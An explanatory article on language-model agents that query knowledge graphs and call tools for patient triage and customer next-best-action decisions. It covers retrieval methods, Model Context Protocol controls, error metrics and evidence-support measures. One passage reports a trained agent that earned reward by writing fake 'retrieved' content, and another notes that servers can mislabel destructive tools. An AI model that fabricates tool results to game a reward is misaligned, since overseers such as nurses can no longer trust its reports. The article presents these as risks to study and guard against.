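# AI agents that reason over knowledge graphs and call tools: reliability and oversight in triage and next-best-action decisions

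## What is a knowledge-graph agent, and what do triage and next best action ask of it?

A knowledge-graph agent is a language model that looks up facts in a knowledge graph, reasons over them in several steps, and then answers a question or takes an action. The graph stores facts as entities (people, medicines, bank accounts) joined by named relations. Software can query the graph and follow these relations from one entity to the next. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) found the term "knowledge graph" in the literature as far back as 1972, though its modern sense dates from 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph. Amazon, Airbnb, Uber and several banks have since built their own.

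Many uses of such an agent are low-stakes, such as finding which gene goes with which disease. The stakes are higher when the answer determines what happens to a particular person, as with two invented people, Ms A and Mr B. Ms A is 74, has heart failure, and left hospital yesterday. She takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and sends in her weight from home because a sudden gain can mean that her body is holding fluid. Mr B is behind on his energy bill and depends on medical equipment at home.

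Triage means sorting people by how urgently they need attention, for example when deciding how soon a nurse should look at Ms A's message. Next best action means choosing among the actions an organisation could take towards one person at one moment, for example when deciding what the energy supplier does about Mr B.

### Two small graphs

A fact in a knowledge graph is a triple, written as subject, relation, object. *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), the latest draft of the format for such data from the web standards body W3C, defines a graph as a set of triples. Here is a small graph for Ms A.

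| Subject | Relation | Object | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms A | has condition | heart failure | her record |
| Ms A | takes | warfarin | her record |
| Ms A | had stay | Stay 1 | her record |
| Stay 1 | ended on | 6 October 2026 | her record |
| Ms A | sent | Reading 1 | her record |
| Reading 1 | has value | 72.4 kg | her record |
| warfarin | interacts with | ibuprofen | general |
| heart failure | has warning sign | rapid weight gain | general |

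The warning that Ms A should be careful with ibuprofen comes from joining two rows that share the entity "warfarin", since no row contains the warning itself. One row records that she takes warfarin, and the other records that warfarin interacts with ibuprofen (taking both raises the risk of bleeding).

The graph includes the entities "Stay 1" and "Reading 1" because a relation in this format joins exactly two things. A weight reading involves a person, a number and a date, so it gets its own node, connected to all three. As W3C puts it, a graph is a static snapshot, so the stay has a date rather than the word "yesterday", which would be false by tomorrow. The agent has to work out from the date that Ms A is one day out of hospital.

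The information missing from the graph matters as much as what it contains. The graph holds only one weight for Ms A, so nobody can tell from it whether she has gained weight. It also has no triple for her taking ibuprofen. Hogan and colleagues note that graphs represent incomplete information by omitting the edge. This is convenient for whoever builds the graph, but a reader can't tell whether Ms A takes no ibuprofen or bought some at a pharmacy and nobody asked.

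Mr B's graph needs only four triples: Mr B holds Account 7; Account 7 is 90 days overdue; Mr B uses an oxygen concentrator; an oxygen concentrator needs mains electricity. The last two together imply that disconnection would be a medical danger. A billing department may well have the first two triples but not the third.

*Knowledge Graphs in Practice* (2023) describes a schema as specifying the types of node and edge in a graph, their properties and the constraints on them. A schema for Ms A's graph could require that "takes" run from a person to a medicine, and so reject "Ms A takes heart failure". It would still accept "Ms A takes warfarin" a month after her doctor stopped the drug.

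An ontology adds general statements about classes, from which software can derive new facts. Hogan and colleagues give the example "all capitals are cities". In Ms A's case, the statement might be that every non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug interacts with warfarin. Once the graph records naproxen as one of those drugs, software can derive the interaction without anyone entering it. In practice, the two terms overlap. *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) describes the ontology inside a knowledge graph as a kind of data schema, usually with rather shallow logic, while most of the graph is data about individual things.

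### General knowledge, personal records and plain tables

The last column of Ms A's table distinguishes general facts from facts about her. A wrong triple about warfarin misleads the agent about every patient who takes the drug, while a wrong triple in Ms A's record misleads it only about her. The two kinds of fact are also usually stored in different places, and often only the general facts are in a graph.

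MedCP, a research system at the University of California, San Francisco, has the usual split between a knowledge graph and patient records. In *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records*, Bellucci, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to both. The biomedical knowledge graph, SPOKE, had about 45 million nodes and 133 million edges linking diseases, genes, drugs and other entities, but it contained no patients. The electronic health records (EHRs, a care provider's digital records of conditions, medicines, measurements, visits and notes) covered more than six million de-identified patients and were stored as ordinary database tables. The agent wrote queries in one language for the graph and another for the tables, and combined the results.

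Bellucci and colleagues ran 100 research questions through two models, with and without the graph, and a physician and a bioinformatician scored each answer from 0 (wrong or misleading) to 2 (fully correct). With the graph, the mean score rose from 1.05 to 1.27 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.84 to 1.02 for Claude Opus 4.8. The gains are real but modest, and scores fell on 22 questions for GPT-5.5 and 15 for Claude Opus 4.8. Two of the system's developers wrote the questions, which concern populations ("How many patients received any statin in the past year?") and not what to do about one patient. The study is therefore decent evidence that graphs and tables work together, but weak evidence on what to do for a patient like Ms A.

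Many working agents don't use a true graph. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, describe EHR agents mainly as systems that translate a clinical request into a query over patient tables. Much of the evidence about these agents also applies to graph agents, because tables and graphs are more alike than they look. Hogan and colleagues follow an imaginary tourist board that keeps redesigning a table of events to cope with missing dates and multiple venues, and ends up with a set of two-column tables, which is effectively a graph. A row with the columns "patient" and "medicine" is a triple. An agent over tables, like an agent over a graph, must turn a question into a query, read the result and decide what to do, and it can fail at each step in the same way. The evidence applies less well to following long chains of relations, for which graph query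 languages have special operators.

### The loop, the tools and the write

A language model on its own answers in a single pass, from whatever is in its prompt and whatever it absorbed in training. An agent goes round a loop. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agentic reasoning, write one turn of it as a product of two probabilities:

π(z, a | h) = π_reason(z | h) × π_exec(a | h, z)

Here h is the history so far (everything the agent has received, written and done), z is a stretch of reasoning and a is an action. The model generates z from h, then a from h and z. The result of the action is added to h, and the next turn begins. A mistake in z therefore feeds into a and stays in h for every later turn. The survey also treats the true state of the world as hidden, so the agent has only observations of it. For example, the agent can retrieve the medicine list in Ms A's record but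 not the contents of her pill box.

Suppose Ms A writes that she weighs 72.4 kg this morning, that her knee hurts, and that her daughter has offered her ibuprofen. The agent calls a tool that lists her medicines and gets back warfarin. It calls another that looks up interactions between warfarin and ibuprofen, and finds one. It requests her weights over the past two weeks and gets a single reading, so it cannot tell whether she is retaining fluid. It places her near the top of the nurse's queue, with a note about the interaction and the missing weight history.

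Each of those steps is a tool call, a structured request from the agent to outside software. Until recently, developers had to build a separate connection for every data source, which is why Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* proposes a common standard. Under the protocol, a server provides tools for using a data source, and a client (the application that runs the model) connects to the server. When the client asks for a list of tools, the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The model picks a tool, the client sends the call with its arguments, and the server returns a result or an error.

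Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes protocol errors from execution errors. A request for a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, which models can seldom fix. A date in the wrong format produces an execution error with an explanation, which the client should pass to the model so it can correct the call and retry. A correctly formatted call about the wrong patient returns that patient's information without an error.

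The protocol is widely used, at least among developers. In July, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, though this figure doesn't show how many agents are at work in clinics. The same release removed sessions from the protocol, so each request now stands alone and the model has to carry any identifier from one call to the next. If a tool creates a draft payment plan for Mr B and returns its number, the later call that confirms the plan must include the correct number.

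The agent's calls for Ms A only read data, except the last, which placed her in the queue. That call was a write action, a tool call that changes a record or has an effect in the world. A bad read can still mislead the agent, but somebody may notice before anything happens, whereas a bad write takes effect immediately. The protocol lets a server label each tool with hints, such as whether it only reads and whether its changes are destructive, and a client should assume that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool annotations, a dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway, so guarantees need stronger controls than hints.

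MedCP has such controls. It instructs the model to generate read-only queries, its server rejects queries that contain write commands, and its database accounts lack write permission, so a write command that got through the first two controls would still fail.

A business prototype that Sandoval built for the graph-database company Neo4j, described in *GraphRAG in action*, shows the looser arrangement. The agent investigates suspicious customers in a graph of 8,000 fictitious customers and can save a summary of an investigation to the graph for later use. Sandoval writes that the agent only adds information and never updates or deletes any. But its tools include a general write tool that accepts updates and deletions, so its permissions don't prevent it from changing or deleting data. Additions can also cause harm, because the next investigation can retrieve a mistaken summary about a customer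 as fact.

The protocol's tools page recommends that a person be able to deny any tool call, including a write. In standards terms this is a "should", not a "must", so the organisation that deploys the agent decides whether to give someone that power.

### What the two decisions have in common

For an agent, a hospital queue and an energy supplier's collections desk are much alike, although the people who study them rarely cite each other.

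Triage and next best action both exist because staff time is limited. A nurse who could ring every patient at once wouldn't need triage, and the supplier would hardly need software to choose between a reminder, a payment plan and a call if it had an adviser for each customer in debt. Giving Ms A higher priority therefore lowers someone else's.

In both cases the records are incomplete, and the gaps are not random. The graph may hold the least information about the people a mistake would harm most. A patient just out of hospital is likely to have a medicine list that is still changing, and a customer who finds it hard to deal with his supplier is less likely to have told it about his oxygen concentrator.

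Mistakes in one direction can also do much more harm than mistakes in the other. An unnecessary call to Ms A takes ten minutes of a nurse's time, while a missed one could end in a bleed or another admission. For Mr B, a needless offer of help costs the supplier a little money, while a disconnection could kill him. An agent should account for this difference when it sets its threshold for acting.

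Neither Ms A nor Mr B chose the system. A shopper can ignore a recommendation they dislike, but Ms A may not know that software set the order of her queue, and Mr B cannot easily see which facts about him led to the letter he received.

### Counting the errors

Undertriage means rating a case as less urgent than the reference standard, and overtriage means rating it as more urgent. The reference standard is often the judgement of clinicians who reviewed the same case, so "truly urgent" means urgent in their judgement. In an invented example, a clinic receives 1,000 messages in a week, 50 of them truly urgent, and an agent flags some for a same-day call.

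| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent flags | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Agent does not flag | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of urgent cases that the agent flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are urgent, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

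The ten unflagged urgent cases are undertriage, and the 95 needless flags are overtriage. Those ten cases are 20% of the urgent patients but 1% of all messages. Either figure can be called the "undertriage rate", so readers need to know the denominator.

No single measure is enough. An agent that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100% but is useless. Positive predictive value depends on how common urgent cases are, as well as on how good the agent is. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages were urgent, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 correct flags and 99 needless ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to about 7%. An agent that did well on a test set full of emergencies can therefore overwhelm staff with needless flags in a clinic where emergencies are rare.

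Capacity also limits how many urgent patients the nurses reach. If they can make 60 calls and work through the 135 flags in no particular order, they will reach about 18 of the 50 urgent patients, even though the agent's sensitivity is still 80%.

The supplier can draw the same table for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a customer needs protection from disconnection, but not for a choice among several actions, because nobody sees what would have happened under the actions it did not take.

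### Where an agent can fail

Between the facts about a person and what finally happens to them there are six points at which things can go wrong.

| Point | Ms A | Mr B |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A doctor stopped her warfarin and nobody updated the list | The supplier has no record of the oxygen concentrator |
| Retrieval | The agent fetches last year's weights | The agent searches billing data and misses the register of medical needs |
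| Inference | It takes "no ibuprofen listed" to mean that she takes none | It takes three missed payments to mean that he refuses to pay |
| Choice | It has the facts right and puts her in the routine queue | It has the facts right and sends a disconnection warning |
| Execution | It books the call for another patient with her surname | It sends the payment plan to his old address |
| Review | A nurse approves the whole queue without opening her message | A supervisor sees the proposed letter but not the medical facts |

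These failures can look identical from the outside, since in every row Ms A or Mr B gets the wrong treatment. They need largely different remedies, because cleaner data won't correct a bad choice and reviewing the choice won't reveal a missing oxygen concentrator.

In MedCP, most of the visible errors were in the middle of the table. Bellucci and colleagues saw few invalid queries. The weaker runs more often had incomplete logic about time, vague searches of the graph, or a poor match between terms in the graph and codes in the patient tables. One answer scored zero because of truncated data, a badly defined group of patients and confused potassium units, any of which would be easy to miss in a fluent paragraph. But MedCP could only read, so its results cannot show how often an agent goes wrong once it has the right facts and the power to act on them. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model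 Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a facility changes hands and the graph has the new operator, but a plan saved earlier still names the old one. The agent could retrieve the right operator and still send a notice to the wrong company. If Mr B's payment plan offer went to the wrong address, he would never learn of it, and the supplier's records would show that he did not reply.

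## How does the agent get from a question to facts in the graph?

When Ms A asks whether she may take ibuprofen, the agent has to translate her question into entities and relations in the graph. The graph links her to a warning in two steps, because it records that she takes warfarin and that warfarin interacts with ibuprofen. Suppose it also holds the triple "heart failure, worsened by, ibuprofen", since drugs of this kind make the body retain fluid. The graph then has two routes from Ms A to ibuprofen, and an agent that finds either one has a reason to warn her.

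Every method starts by matching the entities in the question to nodes in the graph. "She" has to be matched to Ms A's node and not another patient's, and "ibuprofen" to the node for the drug. If the packet in her daughter's hand is labelled Nurofen, and the graph doesn't link that brand to ibuprofen, the search fails at this step. Once the entities are matched, developers have four main ways to find a route from those nodes to the facts.

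### Writing a query

The most direct way is for the model to write a query in the database's own language. Many graph databases use Cypher, graphs in the W3C format use SPARQL, and ordinary tables use SQL. In Cypher, Ms A's question might become:

```
MATCH (:Person {name: 'Ms A'})-[t:TAKES]->(m:Medicine)
      -[:INTERACTS_WITH]-(:Medicine {name: 'ibuprofen'})
WHERE t.stopped IS NULL
RETURN m.name
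```

The first two lines describe a pattern in which Ms A takes a medicine that interacts with ibuprofen. The third line leaves out medicines with a stop date. The database finds every match and returns "warfarin".

This needs little computation from the model, which writes only a few lines and leaves the searching to the database. It also leaves the best trace of the four methods, because anyone with access can read, rerun and correct the query. But the model needs the schema, and small mistakes in the query can change the result. The second line has no arrowhead, so it matches an interaction stored in either direction. With an arrow from ibuprofen to the other medicine, the query would return nothing, because the graph stores the triple as "warfarin interacts with ibuprofen". Without the third line, a drug that Ms A stopped taking years ago would trigger a warning. Even with that line,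 the query can miss an interaction with recently stopped warfarin, which keeps acting for several days after the last tablet.

A wrong name or a wrong arrow produces an empty result, just as a correct query would if there were no interaction. In their survey of graph-based systems, Liu and colleagues list three possible explanations for an empty result: it is the correct answer, the query misrepresents the question, or the graph lacks the fact. Some systems rewrite the query and retry when they get no result. That helps if the query was wrong, but it also encourages the agent to keep changing the question until it finds something.

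Getting the logical form of a query right seems to be harder than filling in the identifiers. ChatKBQA, one of the systems in the survey, first generates the logical form and then fills in identifiers from the graph. Its most common errors on WebQSP, a standard set of questions about public facts, were mistakes in the logical form.

### Following relations one hop at a time

An agent can instead explore the graph step by step, without knowing the whole route in advance. Researchers were training earlier kinds of neural network to do this in 2018, and *Think-on-Graph* (2023) uses a large language model. The model picks a starting entity from the question. Software lists the relations attached to that entity, and the model keeps the N most promising. Software then fetches the entities at the far end of those relations, and the model keeps the best N paths. The model then either answers or goes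 one hop further.

With N = 2, the search for Ms A could start at her node, which has four kinds of relation: "has condition", "takes", "had stay" and "sent". The model keeps "takes", which leads to warfarin, and "has condition", which leads to heart failure. On the next hop, warfarin is linked to ibuprofen by "interacts with", and heart failure is linked to ibuprofen by "worsened by". The agent now has both warnings, so it stops.

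Pruning makes this search practical, but it is also the main risk. With N = 1, the model might keep only "has condition" and never reach the warfarin. A widely used drug can also have hundreds of interactions, and pruning may remove the relevant one. *Think-on-Graph 2.0* (2024) gives the example of a question about a runner's performance, where the model sensibly drops the relation "place of birth" because a location is unlikely to help. By the same logic, the model would drop "had stay" for Ms A because hospital dates look irrelevant to a painkiller, and it would lose any link to a discharge letter that changed her warfarin.

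The direction of a relation causes less trouble here than in a written query, because Think-on-Graph looks for triples with the current entity in either position. Think-on-Graph 2.0 also marks each relation's direction. Time is a bigger problem, because a path such as "Ms A, takes, warfarin" has no date unless the agent retrieves one.

Think-on-Graph needs many model calls because the model reads and scores candidates at every hop. Version 2.0 makes fewer calls by scoring the relations of all current entities together. The trace is a list of paths, which a nurse could follow, but it is complete only if the software also logs the paths that the model discarded. According to Liu and colleagues, when Think-on-Graph reaches its depth limit without enough facts, it can answer from the model's memory. In that case, there may be no path supporting the answer.

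A missing edge also stops the search, even when another path exists. Wang, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting*, illustrate this with a question about where Alan Turing broke codes. If the graph has no edge from Turing to Bletchley Park, an agent looking for one fails, although the graph could still show that Turing was a member of Hut 8 and that Hut 8 was at Bletchley Park. They reran Think-on-Graph with GPT-5.2 on two question sets after randomly removing 40% of the triples. It answered 59.2% of the harder set and 70.2% of WebQSP. Their own method, which gives the model a numerical encoding of the surrounding subgraph, reached 68.6% and 83.9%. Both methods would probably score lower on patient records, because a model may have learned where Turing worked during training but can't have learned what medication Ms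 A takes.

### Fetching whole paths at once

A third family of methods plans the route first, then retrieves it in one step. In Reasoning on Graphs, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the model predicts a sequence of relations, and software retrieves every path in the graph that matches the sequence. For Ms A, the sequence might be "takes, then interacts with". Software would return the path through warfarin to ibuprofen, along with paths to everything else that interacts with her medicines, and the model would answer from those paths.

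Planning first takes far fewer steps than exploring, but the agent commits to a plan before it has seen any facts. If the plan contains "is prescribed" and the graph's relation is "takes", the plan matches nothing. If the plan covers only interactions, the agent misses the danger to her heart. The trace is fairly good, since it consists of the plan and the paths that matched it.

Graph-constrained reasoning restricts what the model can write as it writes. Software collects all paths up to a certain length and arranges them as a tree of permitted continuations. While the model writes a path, the software blocks any word fragment that would leave the tree. After "Ms A, takes," the only permitted continuation is "warfarin", so the model can't invent a medicine. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) describes a version that extends the permitted set as the model writes. It begins with the triples that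 contain the question's entity as subject or object, adds the neighbours of each new entity, and follows several chains at once. Its prompt includes the graph, so the graph must be small enough to fit. Both methods need control over the model's word-by-word output, which is easy for developers who run the model themselves but often impossible through a company's interface.

The constraint guarantees that a path exists in the graph, but the path may be irrelevant. For example, "Ms A has heart failure, which has the warning sign rapid weight gain" is a valid path but doesn't help with a question about ibuprofen. The constraint also doesn't apply to the final answer. Liu and colleagues report that on ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), a set of questions that need several hops, removing the constraint made the paths behind correct answers much less likely to match the graph but hardly changed accuracy.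 So the model often didn't need the path to answer correctly.

Other systems retrieve a subgraph and trim it before the model reads it, which can remove information the model needs. In one experiment in the same survey, a smaller subgraph helped a neural network spot likely answers, but the language model then answered worse because some of the connecting paths were missing. The equivalent for Ms A would be keeping the nodes for her and ibuprofen but deleting the one for warfarin.

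### Training an agent to search

The three approaches so far mostly rely on instructions or worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many searches and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces KG-R1, a small model trained in this way. It has only four search actions:

| Action | Returns | Example |
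|---|---|---|
| get_tail_relations | relations that start at an entity | Ms A: has condition, takes, had stay, sent |
| get_tail_entities | entities that a relation leads to | Ms A, takes: warfarin |
| get_head_relations | relations that end at an entity | ibuprofen: interacts with, worsened by |
| get_head_entities | entities that a relation comes from | interacts with, ibuprofen: warfarin |

These actions are enough to follow any path in the graph, whatever its schema, but the agent has to get the direction right. If it starts from ibuprofen and calls the first action, it gets nothing, because both triples end at ibuprofen. If it starts from Ms A, it can list her relations, fetch her medicines, list the relations of warfarin and fetch what warfarin interacts with. Those steps use four of the five turns it normally has, which leaves little room for checking a date.

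Training compares 16 attempts at each question. Each turn t in an attempt gets a score G, and the agent learns from how that score compares with the average:

G_t = r_t + λR

A_t = (G_t − mean of G) / (standard deviation of G + ε)

Here r_t is the reward for the turn itself, given mainly for a well-formed step and a query that returns something meaningful. R is the reward for the whole attempt, given for a correct answer and for retrieving a correct entity at some point. The constant λ sets the balance between the two, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If A is positive, training makes that turn more likely. Without the turn rewards, accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points on both WebQSP and CWQ.

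This scheme trains the agent only on questions that some path in the graph can answer, and it rewards queries that find something. The agent therefore gets little practice with queries that correctly return an empty list. This is a problem for safety questions, where a nurse needs to be able to trust that an empty list means "no interaction".

The same paper compares KG-R1 with the earlier methods, and its figures for small models are below. Accuracy is the percentage of questions answered correctly, and tokens are the word fragments the model reads and writes.

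| Method | WebQSP | CWQ | Four other question sets | Tokens per WebQSP question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 21.4 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 152 |
| Think-on-Graph | 65.0 | 32.3 | 56.8 | 6,455 |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 79.9 | 46.3 | 20.8 | 815 |
| KG-R1 | 82.8 | 65.3 | 77.5 | 3,237 |

Reasoning on Graphs uses few tokens and does well on familiar questions, but its accuracy drops sharply on new ones, probably because its planner learned the relations of one graph. Think-on-Graph does better on new questions but uses about eight times as many tokens. KG-R1 does well on both familiar and new questions. The KG-R1 paper bases its efficiency claim on output tokens, about 309 per question. When input tokens are included, KG-R1 uses half as many tokens as Think-on-Graph and four times as many as Reasoning on Graphs.

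The last accuracy column also needs careful reading, because two of the four sets use Freebase, the same graph as the training questions, and the average depends heavily on one large set on which KG-R1 scored 83.4%. On QALD-10, which uses a different graph, KG-R1 scored 42.0%, against 51.0% for Think-on-Graph. The researchers also extracted a two-hop neighbourhood for each WebQSP and CWQ question beforehand, which makes the search much easier than it would be in a hospital's full graph.

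KG-R1 leaves a readable log of calls and results, but the agent's own text can't safely replace that log. When the researchers trained the model with a different algorithm, it learned to earn the reward by writing fake "retrieved" content in the expected format. A hospital should therefore take the log from the graph server. The log also shows how much the agent relies on memory. On CWQ, KG-R1 answered 65.3% of questions correctly but retrieved a correct entity for only 52.1%, so for at least 13% of questions it gave a correct answer that the graph had not supplied.

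A later agent, *KG-Reasoner* (Wang and Yu, 2026), can also backtrack. When it decides that a path has failed, it returns to an earlier entity and tries another path. If "has condition" led to a dead end, for example, it could go back to Ms A and try "takes". Wang and Yu inserted mistakes into correct chains of reasoning and trained the model to notice and repair them. Using the same 30-billion-parameter model throughout, they got 67.7% on CWQ with a pipeline modelled on Think-on-Graph, 75.3% with a single continuous search, and 78.1% once they added backtracking. The first gain may come partly from the extra training as well as from the continuous search. The gain of about three points from backtracking is useful but modest. Wang and Yu acknowledge that the training takes a lot of computing power, and that missing or wrong links still make the agent fail.

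### MedCP: hospital records and a graph together

Most of these experiments use questions about films, places and famous people. MedCP is a more relevant test, because its agent queries real hospital records as well as the SPOKE graph. The agent writes its queries in Cypher for the graph and SQL for the hospital tables, and it can first look up the graph's schema and the list of tables.

MedCP is a research tool, and the study did not use it for anyone's care. The records were de-identified, so the agent couldn't look up Ms A even if she were among the patients. One question was which diseases biologically related to multiple sclerosis the hospital diagnoses most often. With the SPOKE graph, the agent looked up the related diseases and then counted their diagnoses in the records. Without the graph, the model had to draw up the list itself from broad categories such as autoimmune disease.

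Bellucci and colleagues fixed their 100 questions before running any of them and sorted them into ten levels of difficulty, from counting statin users to comparing side effects within six months of a new prescription. Splitting the mean scores (out of 2) by difficulty shows where the graph helped:

| Questions | GPT-5.5, no graph | GPT-5.5, graph | Claude Opus 4.8, no graph | Claude Opus 4.8, graph |
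|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 1.05 | 1.27 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| Easier 50 | 1.35 | 1.53 | 1.19 | 1.54 |
| Harder 50 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Both overall gains are statistically significant. On the harder half of the questions, Claude Opus 4.8 gained nothing, and GPT-5.5's gain could be due to chance (p = 0.079). A score of 1 means mostly correct with small flaws, and the better model with the graph only just reached that level on average on these harder questions.

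Claude Opus 4.8's results are also strange. It improved from 1.29 to 1.55 on the 40 questions that needed only hospital records, but showed no significant gain on the 40 that needed both sources. If facts from the graph were responsible, the reverse should have happened, as it roughly did with GPT-5.5. Each combination was run only once, so some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. The graders saw unlabeled answers, but they also had to inspect the queries, so they could often have guessed which runs had the graph.

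For the questions that scored lower with the graph (22 for GPT-5.5 and 15 for Claude Opus 4.8), Bellucci and colleagues blame specific mistakes in building queries and handling medical terminology, not a general problem with adding a graph. Their examples of weak runs make this plausible. An agent might find the right candidates in the graph but then search the patient records for only some of them. In Ms A's case, that would be like retrieving every drug that interacts with warfarin and checking her list for half of them. Other errors were in the SQL, such as using a wrong denominator or counting people as new users of an antidepressant without checking whether they had taken it before. But the study can't show that these mistakes, rather than chance, caused each drop. Even if they did, that would be little reassurance to a hospital, because it can't use the graph without queries.

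With the graph, the median number of tokens per question rose only from about 37,000 to 46,000 for GPT-5.5 and from 69,000 to 70,000 for Claude Opus 4.8. KG-R1 used far fewer tokens, 3,237, but on much easier questions. The median run with the graph took about five to seven minutes, including network delays and retries.

A second experiment tested the graph on its own with 617 questions about genes and diseases. In the multiple-choice part, the model had to pick which one of five genes is linked to two given diseases.

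| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, from memory | 75.2% | 80.7% |
| Multiple choice, with the graph | 90.2% | 87.6% |
| True or false, from memory | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| True or false, with the graph | 89.4% | 91.6% |
| Wrong choices that the graph corrected | 60 of 76 | 37 of 59 |
| Correct choices that the graph turned wrong | 14 of 230 | 16 of 247 |

The multiple-choice gains are large, and an example shows how the graph helps. When asked for a gene linked to both opiate dependence and small cell lung cancer, both models answered from memory with RBFOX1, which is widely studied in addiction and psychiatric disorders. The correct answer was the less well-known ADGRV1, which GPT-5.5 found in the graph. The differences are small enough to be due to chance on true-or-false questions, which the models already answered correctly at least 90% of the time without help.

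The last row shows that using the graph can also introduce errors. About 6% of the answers that each model had got right from memory became wrong once it could use the graph. The net effect was still clearly positive, but an average can hide these new errors. The test also somewhat favours the graph. The question set was released with an earlier system from the same group that also used SPOKE, so the graph may well contain the facts behind the questions.

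MedCP keeps every query and the code for any later analysis, so an expert can rerun the work and see which data produced a number. Bellucci and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why the model chose a particular query. Readers also can't spot a query that the agent should have run but didn't, unless they already know what to look for.

### Searching the notes as well

Much of the important information about a patient is in letters and reports, which a query over coded fields can't search. In *Unlocking electronic health records*, Thio, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested a hybrid system called MediGRAF. A model translates the question into a Cypher query, which the system runs on a patient graph. At the same time, a second search represents the question and passages from discharge notes and radiology reports as lists of numbers, then uses these to pick the passages closest in meaning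 to the question. The system puts both sets of results into one prompt, and a model writes the answer.

The graph covered ten patients and had 5,973 nodes and 5,963 relations. Each diagnosis, medicine or test result belongs to one admission, and each admission to one patient, so every fact is at most two hops from the patient. Two people with pneumonia get separate pneumonia nodes, which keeps their data apart. But the graph has no general knowledge and no relations between medicines. It could supply Ms A's medicine list, but the warning about ibuprofen would have to come from a note or from the model's memory.

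Cypher alone gave the correct result for 80 of 100 simple questions, such as the number of admissions, and for 16 of 31 questions that needed several relations or some reasoning about time. Thio and colleagues attribute the failures on simple questions mainly to facts that were only in the notes. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the queries, was a small model and is now old, so current models would probably do better, but they still couldn't retrieve facts from fields that nobody had filled in.

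The study reports that the hybrid system scored 100% on both groups of questions. This means that the relevant information reached the model's prompt, not that the final answer was correct. The study didn't measure how much irrelevant material was also retrieved, and a search that retrieves enough text will usually include the right passage.

Two physicians graded the written answers to ten complex questions, giving average accuracy scores of 4.4 and 4.9 out of 5. Neither flagged any answer as unsafe, defined as inventing a condition or medicine, or contradicting a known reason not to give a treatment. That is encouraging, but a system that gave unsafe answers 10% of the time would still have about a 35% chance of giving none in ten.

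The hybrid's answers are also harder to trace to their sources than those from a query alone. When the graph results and the passages are in the same prompt, the model sometimes can't link a sentence in its answer to the right source. Suppose Ms A's coded list still includes warfarin, but her discharge letter records that a doctor stopped it. The hybrid is more likely than a Cypher query to find the letter. But if the answer mentions warfarin without a source, the nurse can't tell whether the information came from the old list or the new letter.

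## How can one tell whether the graph supports the answer, and what if the graph is wrong?

An agent can give the right answer about Ms A without looking up the facts that support it. It may rely on a drug interaction from its training data, or guess which medicines she takes. The nurse can't tell from the answer alone whether the agent looked up the facts.

In *Clearing the FoG*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish correct, reached and supported answers. An answer is correct if it matches the reference answer. It is reached if the reference answer appears anywhere among the entities that the agent's queries returned. It is supported if the retrieved triples are enough to derive it, meaning that the question, written as a formal query and run on those triples alone, would return the reference answer.

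Take the question "Which of Ms A's medicines interacts with ibuprofen?" The answer is warfarin, and deriving it takes two triples, "Ms A takes warfarin" and "warfarin interacts with ibuprofen". Sun and colleagues measure how much of this evidence an agent found:

coverage = |T ∩ S| / |S|

Here T is the set of triples that the agent retrieved, S is a set of "gold" triples known to support the answer, and the bars count the members of a set. Three agents that all answer "warfarin" can score very differently:

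| The agent retrieves | Correct | Reached | Supported | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | yes | no | no | 0 |
| "Ms A takes warfarin" | yes | yes | no | 1/2 |
| both triples | yes | yes | yes | 1 |

The agent in the middle row found warfarin on her list and supplied the interaction from memory, which is fairly harmless because the interaction is well known. Another agent might retrieve only "warfarin interacts with ibuprofen" and assume that a woman of 74 with heart failure takes warfarin. Its coverage would also be 1/2, but it would be guessing a fact about the patient, and it would guess the same for someone who doesn't take the drug.

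Coverage can also be too strict. For the question of whether Ms A should avoid ibuprofen, the graph has a second route to the answer, through her heart failure. An agent that follows this route has a fully supported answer but zero coverage if the gold triples are the two about warfarin. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is sufficient for support but not necessary.

### Rewarding the evidence

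Agents often stop early because their training pays them to. The usual reward depends on the final answer, sometimes with a bonus for retrieving it, so an agent that finds one triple of two can earn full marks. FoG, the training method in *Clearing the FoG*, adds a reward for each turn t:

r_t = (gold triples retrieved for the first time in turn t) / |S|

In Ms A's case, fetching her medicine list earns a reward of 1/2, fetching the interaction earns another 1/2, and fetching either again earns nothing. When Sun and colleagues rewarded repeats as well, the share of queries that fetched a gold triple the agent already had rose from 8.6% to 29.4%.

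This reward needs a list of gold triples for every training question, and finding them after the question is written takes a lot of work. FoG therefore builds each question backwards from its last step. A language model might start with "Which painkiller interacts with warfarin?", then replace "warfarin" with "the medicine that Ms A takes". Each replacement adds a step to the question and a known triple to its evidence. Software then runs the matching query to check that it still returns the answer. The real questions came from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and 6,588 passed the checks.

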